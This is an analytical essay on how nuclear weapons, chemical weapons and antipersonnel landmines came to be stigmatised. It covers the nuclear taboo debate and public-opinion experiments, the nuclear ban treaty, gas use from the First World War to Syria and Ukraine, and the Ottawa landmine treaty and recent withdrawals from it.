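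Support for a South Korean bomb falls when people have to consider the costs, but it doesn't disappear. Researchers at Seoul National University found that 37% would back one even under "permanent" economic sanctions, according to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*.

Advocates of a South Korean bomb still argue that the country has no choice. The politicians and academics whom Farago cites point to North Korea's arsenal, the assertiveness of Russia and China, and doubts about American protection, and they don't claim that a bomb would make the country great. Their arguments resemble the excuses made in Ukraine, although people who sincerely feared an attack would say the same things without feeling any shame. The government's reason for refusing is also practical. *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026), from the Russian state news agency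 Sputnik, reports that South Korean authorities have repeatedly ruled out nuclear weapons because of the threat of sanctions.

Politicians have also become more outspoken. Cha (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, writes that President Yoon Suk Yeol "broke taboo" when he said in 2023 that South Korea had the scientific and technical skill to become a nuclear state quickly and easily. That sounds like a boast, though about ability rather than possession. Americans still distinguish between nuclear technology and nuclear weapons. In an October 2026 survey, 58% supported South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines but 71% opposed its having nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026).

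The best evidence that reputation still restrains South Korea is an early 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. It covered South Korean officials, legislators, academics, policy experts and business leaders. Cha reports that only 34% favoured a South Korean bomb. The opponents' main reason was fear of international condemnation, lost reputation and sanctions, ahead of damage to the American alliance. Because the survey groups sanctions with reputation, it can't show how much either matters alone.

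Their opposition also depends on that alliance. If the United States abandoned its commitment, for example by withdrawing its troops, 51% of the opponents would change their minds. Support would then rise to about 61%, even if everyone undecided stayed undecided. Sagan warned in 1996 that although American nuclear guarantees give allies a reason not to build their own weapons, they also lead other countries to see making nuclear threats as part of being a great power.

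## How did using nuclear weapons become taboo, and how strong is the taboo?

In the 1950s the people responsible for America's nuclear weapons expected them to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, would inevitably come to count as conventional. People had long believed that new weapons become ordinary in time, and Tannenwald tries to explain why nuclear weapons did not.

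Nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma at first. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and almost the only protesters were pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. But armies had used poison gas in the First World War and mostly did not use it in the Second. In June 1945, a group of scientists on the bomb project suggested that public disapproval might likewise keep the new weapon from being used. American officials soon began to worry that this would happen, and the War Department played down the evidence of radiation sickness in Japan, apparently to stop people comparing the bomb with gas.

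### Four routes to a taboo

Tannenwald traces the taboo to public protest, Cold War rivalry, the choices of individual leaders, and habit.

Protest became a mass movement after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954. Fallout from such tests was spreading around the world, and scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. People in North America, Western Europe and Japan marched, signed petitions and sailed boats into the test zones. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, appealed on the radio for an end to testing. The campaigners changed how people pictured the bomb, from a very large explosive to something more like a poison. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country shouldn't be the first to use nuclear weapons. In August 1958, when Eisenhower's advisers spoke enthusiastically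 about new thermonuclear weapons, he replied that world opinion was more powerful. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, which was the first time states had agreed to ban the testing of a weapon.

The Soviet Union had a more selfish reason to condemn the bomb. It had the larger conventional army and the West relied more on nuclear weapons, so a norm against using them would mainly restrict the West. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s, the Soviet Union proposed to prohibit using nuclear weapons while building its own. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a "ban the bomb" petition in Stockholm, which Tannenwald says 500 million people quickly signed. American officials called this propaganda, and much of it was, but it was hard to dismiss because many people who weren't communists agreed with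 it. Both superpowers felt they had to take part in disarmament talks, however cynically, to look respectable, and the talks gave critics a regular occasion to condemn the bomb.

The main example of an individual leader who shaped the taboo is Harry Truman, the only president to have ordered a nuclear attack. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombings and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian commission rather than the military, and only the president could authorise their use. Although he later began an enormous nuclear build-up, these early decisions set nuclear weapons apart from other bombs when it was still unclear how people would regard them. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently or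 not at all.

Habit then strengthened the taboo. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs worried afterward that this had set a precedent, and wanted a clearer decision on whether the weapons would be available in the next war. More crises followed, over Indochina and the Taiwan Strait, and each one that passed without a nuclear strike made a later strike a bigger break with custom. For this argument, it hardly matters whether the original reasons for holding back were fear, scruple, a shortage of bombs or luck. By the time Richard Nixon took office in 1969, during the Vietnam War, he and his adviser Henry Kissinger could talk about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. But Tannenwald says they knew other people's beliefs prevented it, even if they didn't share those beliefs.

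### A taboo the United States didn't want

The American government spent most of the 1950s trying to stop the taboo, although realists would expect such a rule to come from the strongest states and to suit them. In the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons. That October Dulles told the National Security Council that they had to find some way to remove the taboo, and the administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. The next year NATO approved answering a conventional Soviet attack with tactical nuclear weapons, and the United States moved large numbers of them to Europe.

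Dulles also tried to change how people thought about the weapons by attacking what he called a false distinction between nuclear and conventional arms. In 1957 he wrote that newer weapons could confine most of their destruction and radiation to the target, so using them needn't do widespread harm. Western governments watched peace groups, withheld information about radiation and spread propaganda that they sometimes knew was false.

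The campaign failed, as Dulles and Eisenhower both conceded. In 1957 Dulles said that world opinion wasn't ready to accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make America look like a ruthless military power, as Germany had. He didn't think the weapons were wrong, and he expected world opinion to accept them eventually.

Weaker states kept up the pressure through the United Nations. In 1948 a UN commission defined a new category, weapons of mass destruction, which grouped atomic bombs with lethal chemical and biological weapons. The phrase came from language that Vannevar Bush, an American official, had drafted in 1945, mainly with biological weapons in mind. After decolonisation, states outside both Cold War alliances had a majority in the General Assembly, and from 1961 they passed resolutions that equated using nuclear weapons with crimes against humanity. The United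 States consistently voted against these resolutions, but its internal documents show that officials felt obliged to demonstrate progress on arms control. In 1967 it accepted the first legal limit on its right to use nuclear weapons by joining an agreement to keep them out of Latin America.

This supports Petrova's view that a norm can spread against the wishes of a great power, although here the other superpower was helping. American leaders were also unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because they had to consider voters and democratic allies. In 1957 Dulles told colleagues that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, objected to nuclear weapons on religious grounds, and that the United States couldn't disregard such opinions.

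### Shameful to use, respectable to own

The taboo covers only first use, so states can own nuclear weapons, threaten to use them and train crews to launch them without breaking it. The taboo also isn't a law. In 1996 the World Court found that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "generally" unlawful, but it couldn't decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake.

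Tannenwald argues that the taboo became established in the 1960s because governments accepted that nuclear weapons were for deterrence and not for use. This gave the weapons a respectable purpose. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the American secretaries of defence and state, made it known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO continued to threaten first use.

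People also defended the line between nuclear and conventional weapons when crossing it might have seemed harmless. In 1974 the United States dropped a programme to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, partly because some officials thought it would get people used to them. A few years later protesters in America and Europe opposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon that produces less blast and more radiation, and President Carter decided not to build it. The bomb was hardly more inhumane than the far more destructive warheads America already had, but critics feared that its small size would make nuclear war seem more acceptable. The United States kept the larger warheads, which the taboo didn't threaten because few people could imagine using them.

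The official policies of other nuclear-armed states vary. Russia abandoned the Soviet promise of no first use in 1993, when its conventional forces were weak, and said in 2000 that it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. India, which had condemned nuclear weapons as immoral for years, tested several in 1998 and promised the next year not to use them first. In 2003 it made an exception for chemical and biological attacks. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are much weaker than India's, refused to make the same promise. Israel's leaders, according to the historian Avner Cohen, were reluctant to consider nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973 partly for moral reasons. So the taboo probably has some force outside the United States, but Tannenwald, who studied American decisions far more closely than those of other countries, doubts that it is universal.

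### Deterrence, prudence or tradition

Fear of retaliation explains well why the superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other. It explains less well why they didn't use them against opponents that couldn't strike back, such as North Vietnam, though even there the United States had to think about the Soviet Union and China. It doesn't fit the dates well either. Tannenwald points out that the superpowers reached their stalemate only in the 1960s, and Dulles was already complaining about a taboo in 1953.

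A broader version of the argument is that avoiding nuclear war is just good sense. The weapons are enormously destructive, there's no defence against them, and once somebody has used one it's unclear where the war would stop. "None at all" is also the easiest limit for enemies to agree on without talking, because it stands out more than "only small ones" does, which makes it what game theorists call a focal point. Tannenwald accepts much of this but doubts that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was obvious from the start. Dulles spent years trying to draw the line between weapons that destroy cities and weapons that don't, and small nuclear weapons overlap with large conventional ones in their effects. Tannenwald thinks it took politics to make the nuclear line stand out.

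Sagan prefers to call non-use a tradition, which he thinks rests on material interests and worry about precedents. An American president who used a nuclear weapon would make it easier for others to do so later, perhaps against Americans. A tradition should collapse once somebody breaks it, whereas a taboo should survive because people condemn the offender and still believe the act is wrong, so nobody can find out which one non-use is without a nuclear strike. Tannenwald thinks a nuclear attack by terrorists or an isolated state might even strengthen the taboo, if others reacted with enough horror and didn't respond in kind. But she concedes that even a limited strike might destroy it, because there are few states, everyone would see the violation, and there is no large group of bystanders to carry on as before. If the taboo is that fragile, it isn't very different from Sagan's tradition.

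The distinction may not matter much for the question of stigma, though. Eisenhower and Dulles thought using nuclear weapons would make others despise the United States, and they resented this. They didn't themselves feel that using the weapons was unthinkable. Rusk, who did have moral objections, also thought about reputation, and wrote that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. These are unusually good records of leaders worrying about disgrace, since several come from private meetings where nobody needed to impress the public. But Eisenhower had other reasons for caution, so the records don't show that he would have used the bomb in Korea or against China if he hadn't worried about disgrace.

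### What people say they would approve

If Americans regarded nuclear weapons as taboo, they would refuse to use them even to help win a war. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of a story and answer the same questions.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked several hundred Americans whether they would prefer a conventional or a nuclear strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Most of those who still objected feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow, as Sagan's account of non-use as a tradition would predict. The researchers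 concluded that the public's aversion was weak and had little in common with a taboo.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) then made the choice more like the one Truman faced. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, and the American invasion that follows gets stuck. The president can press on to Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. The polling company YouGov put this to a representative sample of several hundred Americans in July 2015, with these results:

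| Version of the attack on Mashhad | Preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | about 67% |
| Nuclear bomb that kills 100,000 civilians | about 56% |
| Nuclear bomb that kills 2 million civilians | about 48% |

The first two rows differ only in the weapon, so the difference of about 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the nuclear label reduces support. Saving American soldiers still mattered more to most people than whether the weapon was nuclear. About 59% said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, and about as many approved when the bomb killed 2 million people.

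Americans aren't unusual in their willingness to support nuclear strikes. In experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022) found many people in all four countries who would support a nuclear strike that had a military advantage.

Most Americans already opposed first use in polls from the 1950s. These results are compatible with that finding because the polls were about general policy, whereas the experiments described a specific war in which the enemy was clearly guilty and restraint would mean more American deaths. People can sincerely believe in a rule and still abandon it when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. Public attitudes did change over the decades. Approval of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings fell from 86% in 1945 to slightly over half in 1994, although Tannenwald notes that Americans had also become less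 racist towards the Japanese.

The design of the surveys also affects the answers. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the Iran experiment and found that Americans were less willing to bomb civilians when the survey prompted them to think about law or ethics. In a real crisis, people would certainly bring up law and ethics, but they would bring up the dead soldiers too. The survey scenarios also include information that no adviser could provide, such as a reliable forecast of how many people each option would kill. And respondents had to choose between two terrible options, while real governments usually have others.

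### What this says about leaders

These surveys don't show that a president would use nuclear weapons. Respondents spend a few minutes on the question and bear no responsibility for the answer, whereas a president hears from generals, diplomats and allies, and has to live with having given the order. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, looked at records of American war games from the Cold War, in which officials and officers played out crises. The players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys would suggest. War games aren't real either, but the players in these were the kind of people who would take part in a real decision.

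American surveys also leave out foreign opinion. Dulles worried most about what Germans, Asians and the rest of the world would think. A strike that 59% of Americans approved of could still disgrace the United States everywhere else, and a president might hold back for that reason alone.

The surveys undermine the idea that voters would reliably stop a leader who wanted to use the bomb. Public opposition was a large part of how the taboo restrained Eisenhower. A president today who said that a nuclear strike would save thousands of American soldiers might well get majority support, at least for a while. The taboo would then depend on how officials and allies felt about it and how much the president cared, which is narrower support than the word "taboo" suggests.

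### The attempt to make possession shameful

Campaigners and non-nuclear states had long wanted to go further and condemn the weapons themselves. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), members promise not to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow others to deploy them on their territory. They must also help victims of past use and testing.

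Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) makes no exception for five of the nuclear-armed states. It also rejects the compromise of the 1960s, because a state can't practise deterrence without threatening to use the weapons. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reports that the treaty's members made this explicit at a meeting in March 2025, declaring that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival.

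The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none of the nine has joined the treaty, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. They said the treaty was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with more than 70 years of peace in Europe and North Asia. They also said they wouldn't accept any claim that it contributed to international law binding on them. They evidently felt that nuclear weapons needed defending, but they presented possession as a service to peace and didn't apologise for it.

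Most countries under American protection have also stayed out of the treaty. Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, didn't even send an observer to the treaty's first review conference, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. Italy also declined to observe the 2025 meeting. The members do include three European Union states, Austria, Ireland and Malta, as well as South Africa, which destroyed the bombs it built, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the arsenal it inherited from the Soviet Union.

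By the end of November 2026, the nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). This is past Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point of a third of all states, but the norm hasn't started to spread by itself. Only two states have become parties since February 2025, when there were 73. The states that have nuclear weapons, which are the most critical ones, haven't joined.

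South Africa presided over the review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Setsuko Thurlow, a 94-year-old survivor of Hiroshima, told delegates that deterrence was madness and an illusion. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, rejected the argument that international tension is a reason to delay disarmament. The final document was meant to be a plan of action for the next five years. Delegates discussed how to recruit more members and how to verify disarmament if a nuclear-armed state ever joined. Kazakhstan and Kiribati were promoting an international fund to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*.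 Such a fund could do a lot of good without making any government ashamed of its arsenal.

Outside the conference, governments were placing more value on nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars* (2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures showing that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired. In March President Macron announced that France would add to its 290 warheads. In May a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut a direct call for Washington and Moscow to begin talks on a replacement for the expired treaty.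 As the review conference on the ban opened, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in security doctrines and political rhetoric.

Tannenwald warned in 2005 that new roles for nuclear weapons, and loose talk about their usefulness, could weaken the taboo on using them. If she's right, the taboo is partly tied to attitudes toward possession. The more governments praise their arsenals, the harder it may be to maintain the belief that using them would always be wrong.

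## How did chemical weapons and landmines lose respectability, and has it lasted?

Chemical weapons and antipersonnel landmines, the small mines that explode when a person steps on them, have lost much more respectability than nuclear weapons, which most of the governments that own them aren't ashamed of. The main armies of the First World War all used gas, and landmines were standard equipment for decades afterward. Treaties now forbid their members even to own these weapons, and members have destroyed tens of millions of mines and the chemical stocks they declared. Russia's war in Ukraine is testing both bans, with very different results so far.

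### A ban on a weapon nobody had

Richard Price's study of chemical weapons is a genealogy, a history of the accidents and power struggles behind moral rules that now seem natural. *Norms and Deterrence*, which he wrote with Tannenwald, starts that history at an 1899 conference in The Hague, where governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell yet, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered.

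In 1915, Germany released chlorine on the Western Front from cylinders instead of shells, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Its enemies soon had gas too, and the prohibition on gas might have ended there.

The effort to ban gas revived partly because of people who wanted more chemical weapons. In Britain and the United States, the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive in peacetime, so both spread wildly exaggerated stories about future gas attacks. Opponents of gas told much the same stories. The resulting fear led governments to try again to ban gas, even though soldiers could protect themselves better against it than against any other recent weapon.

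At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a complete ban on first use anyway. He would have settled for less if others had objected strongly, but they didn't. They thought the ban was nothing new, since the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles had already condemned gas. The ban also didn't seem very important, because countries could still prepare for chemical war. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the main rule against chemical warfare for most of the century.

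So delegates twice agreed to a ban they considered minor, and each time the older ban made the next one easier to accept. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to prohibit gas between the wars without the Hague declaration.

Some politicians still denied that gas was especially inhumane. When the American Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would stop the army from blinding "the next savage race" for an hour and disarming them, and would force soldiers to use bayonets and shrapnel instead. The United States didn't ratify the protocol until 1975. When Italy violated the protocol in the 1930s and Iraq did so in the 1980s, neither claimed that its gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the norm had grown stronger.

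### Who counted as civilised

The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars against one another, and stopped applying once a country outside the agreement joined the war. Taking part in such agreements helped a country count as civilised, and most of the countries that qualified were European. Price argues that this made it harder for advanced countries to gas each other but easier for them to gas people they considered uncivilised.

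Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and said Ethiopia was unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". Some observers then expected gas to be routine in the next European war. Others thought colonial wars were a separate matter, and they were right. When President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States wouldn't use gas first, he said the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed it.

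Governments outside Europe could also use the language of civilisation. Iraq gassed Iranians during the war of the 1980s but didn't admit it until the last year. Its leaders then said that they supported the general rule against chemical weapons but had a right to defend their country. In July 1988 Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, explained that there were different views on the matter: "You are living on a civilized continent." Governments that wanted to be seen as civilised had a reason to avoid gas, but the same idea made it less disgraceful to gas people who were considered uncivilised.

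Gas later came to look like a weapon of the weak, "the poor man's atomic bomb" of countries that couldn't build a real one. Several Arab governments used this condescending comparison to argue that if gas belonged with nuclear weapons in a single category of weapons of mass destruction, countries that condemned gas should give up their nuclear weapons too. They had Israel's arsenal particularly in mind, and some refused for this reason to join the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt still hasn't joined. Price and Tannenwald think even this resistance shows how strong the norm had become, because these governments were criticizing other countries' weapons rather than defending the use of gas.

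The 1993 convention extended the norm from use to possession. Members may not develop, make or keep chemical weapons, and inspectors check that they destroy the ones they have. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it makes no exception for great powers. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stocks, agreed to destroy them, and the United States finished in 2023.

### Was gas just not very useful?

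A simpler explanation is that countries gave up gas because it wasn't a very effective weapon. The wind can blow it back, it is awkward to transport, and trained soldiers with masks can survive it. On this view, governments ban only weapons they can do without, and fear of retaliation in kind deters them from using the rest.

Price and Tannenwald reply that the experts never settled how useful gas was, and that armies often thought it would help in particular circumstances. Their best example is the Pacific war, where Japanese soldiers had dug into caves and tunnels. Gas would have been extremely effective there, and the United States had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. American troops still didn't use it. They attacked the caves with flamethrowers instead, so their restraint with gas can't have come from a general concern for the enemy's suffering.

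Fear of retaliation only partly explains why the two sides refrained from gas warfare in Europe during the Second World War. Both sides warned that they would answer gas with gas, and historians agree that the threats helped. But the same fear didn't stop governments from burning cities or sinking civilian ships. Price and Tannenwald argue that it was so much greater for gas because decades of condemnation had already marked gas as a weapon that countries might not use. The armies were also unprepared for chemical war. Even historians who doubt that morality affected wartime decisions attribute much of this to legal and moral opposition before the war.

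The pattern of violations fits both explanations. Ethiopians and Iranians were outside what Europeans called the civilised world, but they were also poorly protected, so gas worked well against them. The norm probably mattered, as the Pacific war suggests. But it required governments to give up a weapon they could usually fight without, and most restraint has never been tested in a war in which gas looked decisive.

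### Making landmines shameful

Landmines had no equivalent of the Hague declaration. Armies had used them for more than a century, and few people thought them disgraceful before the 1990s. Six aid, medical and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992, and within about five years most of the world's governments had signed a ban.

The campaign against landmines started with medical evidence. Surgeons from the Red Cross and aid groups had treated many people who had stepped on mines in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan. They described how a mine drives soil, plastic and pieces of shoe deep into the leg, so that survivors often need an amputation and several operations. The mines also stayed in the ground after the wars ended, and farmers and children found them. Survivors told diplomats at conferences what had happened to them. One was Tun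 Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine and later accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf.

This evidence turned landmines from a technical matter for soldiers into a humanitarian one on which doctors and victims were the experts. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, counts this kind of reframing as one of four key ingredients of successful campaigns on security, along with uncertainty about policy, plenty of resources and strategic partnerships.

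Campaigners also compared mines with weapons that governments had already banned, a tactic that Price, writing about the landmine campaign in 1998, called grafting. The Chemical Weapons Convention had just shown that countries could abolish a weapon their own armies owned, and mines, like gas, harmed soldiers and civilians alike. The comparison put the burden on governments to explain why they needed mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study, endorsed by dozens of military officers, which found no war whose outcome had depended on antipersonnel mines. So campaigners appealed to horror and also told governments that they would lose little by giving up mines.

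Governments usually negotiated limits on landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Talks there produced only modest limits, because the countries that used mines most could block anything stronger. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's Library of Parliament attributes the success of this approach to working with campaign groups, assembling a coalition of small and middle powers, and deliberately avoiding the CCW. The campaign against autonomous weapons later tried to copy this approach.

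Because the negotiations did not require consensus, the other governments could refuse when the United States asked for an exception for Korea in 1997, and they carried on without American support. That December, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, promising "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land of mines. The treaty came into force in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

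Shame led some states to join the landmine treaty, but early joiners could also expect praise, and most of them weren't planning to use mines in a war. Canada ratified the treaty on the day it signed, having already destroyed its 92,551 mines, and gained a reputation for leadership that is still reflected in the treaty's common name, the Ottawa Treaty.

The practical results were still large. Global Rift cites the campaign's annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as saying that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

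### Countries that never joined

Treaty members were bound by their commitments, so the behavior of countries outside the treaty is a better test of stigma. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, but by the early 2020s researchers for the campaign against landmines counted only about a dozen producers. Governments also largely stopped selling the mines openly. According to Global Rift, even the major countries outside the treaty mostly avoided using them for years.

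The best-documented case is the United States, which announced in 2014 that it would follow nearly all of the landmine ban without joining it, despite long opposition from its military. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* explains this as rhetorical entrapment. American officials had agreed that mines cause humanitarian harm, and campaigners and domestic politicians kept pointing out where policy contradicted this. Successive administrations made concessions to reduce the criticism, but each concession gave critics a new commitment to hold the government to.

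This is good evidence that a norm can influence a powerful outsider, but another explanation is that the United States had little need for mines in the wars it was then fighting. It kept its exception for Korea, the one place where its officials insisted that mines mattered, so the concession doesn't show how much the United States would have sacrificed.

American policy has since moved the other way. In November 2024 the Biden administration decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes survivors protesting at the treaty's review conference, then under way in Cambodia. In 2025 the Trump administration lifted earlier limits on using mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* cites visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered mines in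 or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The evidence shows antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, but the Gator system that apparently dropped them normally scatters antipersonnel mines too.

Other countries outside the treaty never stopped using mines, or started again once they were at war. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, and the 2026 edition adds Iran and North Korea. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 84% were civilians and, where the victims' ages were known, half were children, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running. Shame seems to have affected countries outside the treaty mainly when they didn't expect to need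 mines soon.

### Gas in Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, called it the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in about 25 years. He noted that it moved the United States towards action when more than 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not. President Obama said that the world, not he, had set the red line against using chemical weapons. Price thought this was largely true, though it understated Obama's own part.

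Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the gas attack in Syria was strengthening the norm. Both the government and its opponents denied using gas, so each side evidently thought that admitting it would damage its legitimacy. Governments and newspapers widely condemned the attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* reports Price's similar point about earlier wars, that countries that used gas but wouldn't acknowledge it helped establish the idea that using it was aberrant.

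Later events make this look too hopeful. Syria's government kept using chlorine, and in 2017 international investigators held it responsible for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response, and struck Syria again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria's government denied everything, and Russia kept supporting it. The stigma led other countries to punish Syria, but evidently not severely enough to stop the attacks.

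### Gas in Ukraine

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation into a September 2024 attack in which a drone dropped a tear gas grenade on one of its military posts. The gas was CS, which the convention lets police use but forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW had already confirmed in 2024 that CS was present at several places in Ukraine, but it doesn't usually investigate who used it. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, says the investigation is the first to connect the weapons to the Russian military. The investigation relies partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

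The report is Ukraine's, so its conclusion about who dropped the grenade comes from one side of the war. The laboratory findings are more independent. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that OPCW-approved laboratories found CS in samples from the trench. Ukraine claims to have documented more than 14,000 uses of tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022, about 3,000 of which made soldiers seek medical attention. Senator Reed had imagined gas as a way to take prisoners without killing them, but Western intelligence services have said that Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainians into the open, where they can shoot them.

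Russia denies the allegations. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). In July 2026 he told the OPCW's executive council that Ukrainian forces had used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Tarabrin evidently expects the accusation to damage Ukraine, which makes sense only if other governments still find chemical weapons disgraceful.

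The penalties have been modest. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical weapons and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026), but they can't easily arrest him. The United States and Britain sanctioned the Russian army's chemical defence troops in 2024. The European Union recently extended its sanctions on people involved in chemical weapons and said it was ready to add more (Interfax-Ukraine, *EU calls on Russia to stop using chemical weapons against Ukrainians*).

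Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023. Stigma is supposed to bring this kind of loss of status, but other governments were probably punishing the war as a whole, since the vote came after the invasion and before the OPCW confirmed any tear gas in Ukraine. Russia also already faced such heavy penalties for the invasion that the added sanctions for using gas may have made no difference to its commanders.

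The stigma may still affect which gas Russia uses. The confirmed agent in Ukraine is tear gas, which police use against rioters and which horrifies foreigners much less than sarin would. But Russian troops may use it simply because it is cheap, available and good at driving soldiers out of trenches.

### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They said military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that they had to consider every measure that could strengthen their defence. Lithuania had just left the treaty banning cluster bombs for similar reasons. Saulius Skvernelis, the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, said the enemy was "not bound by any conventions", according to TRT World's *Poland,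 Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, so the four countries had given up a weapon that their most likely attacker kept.

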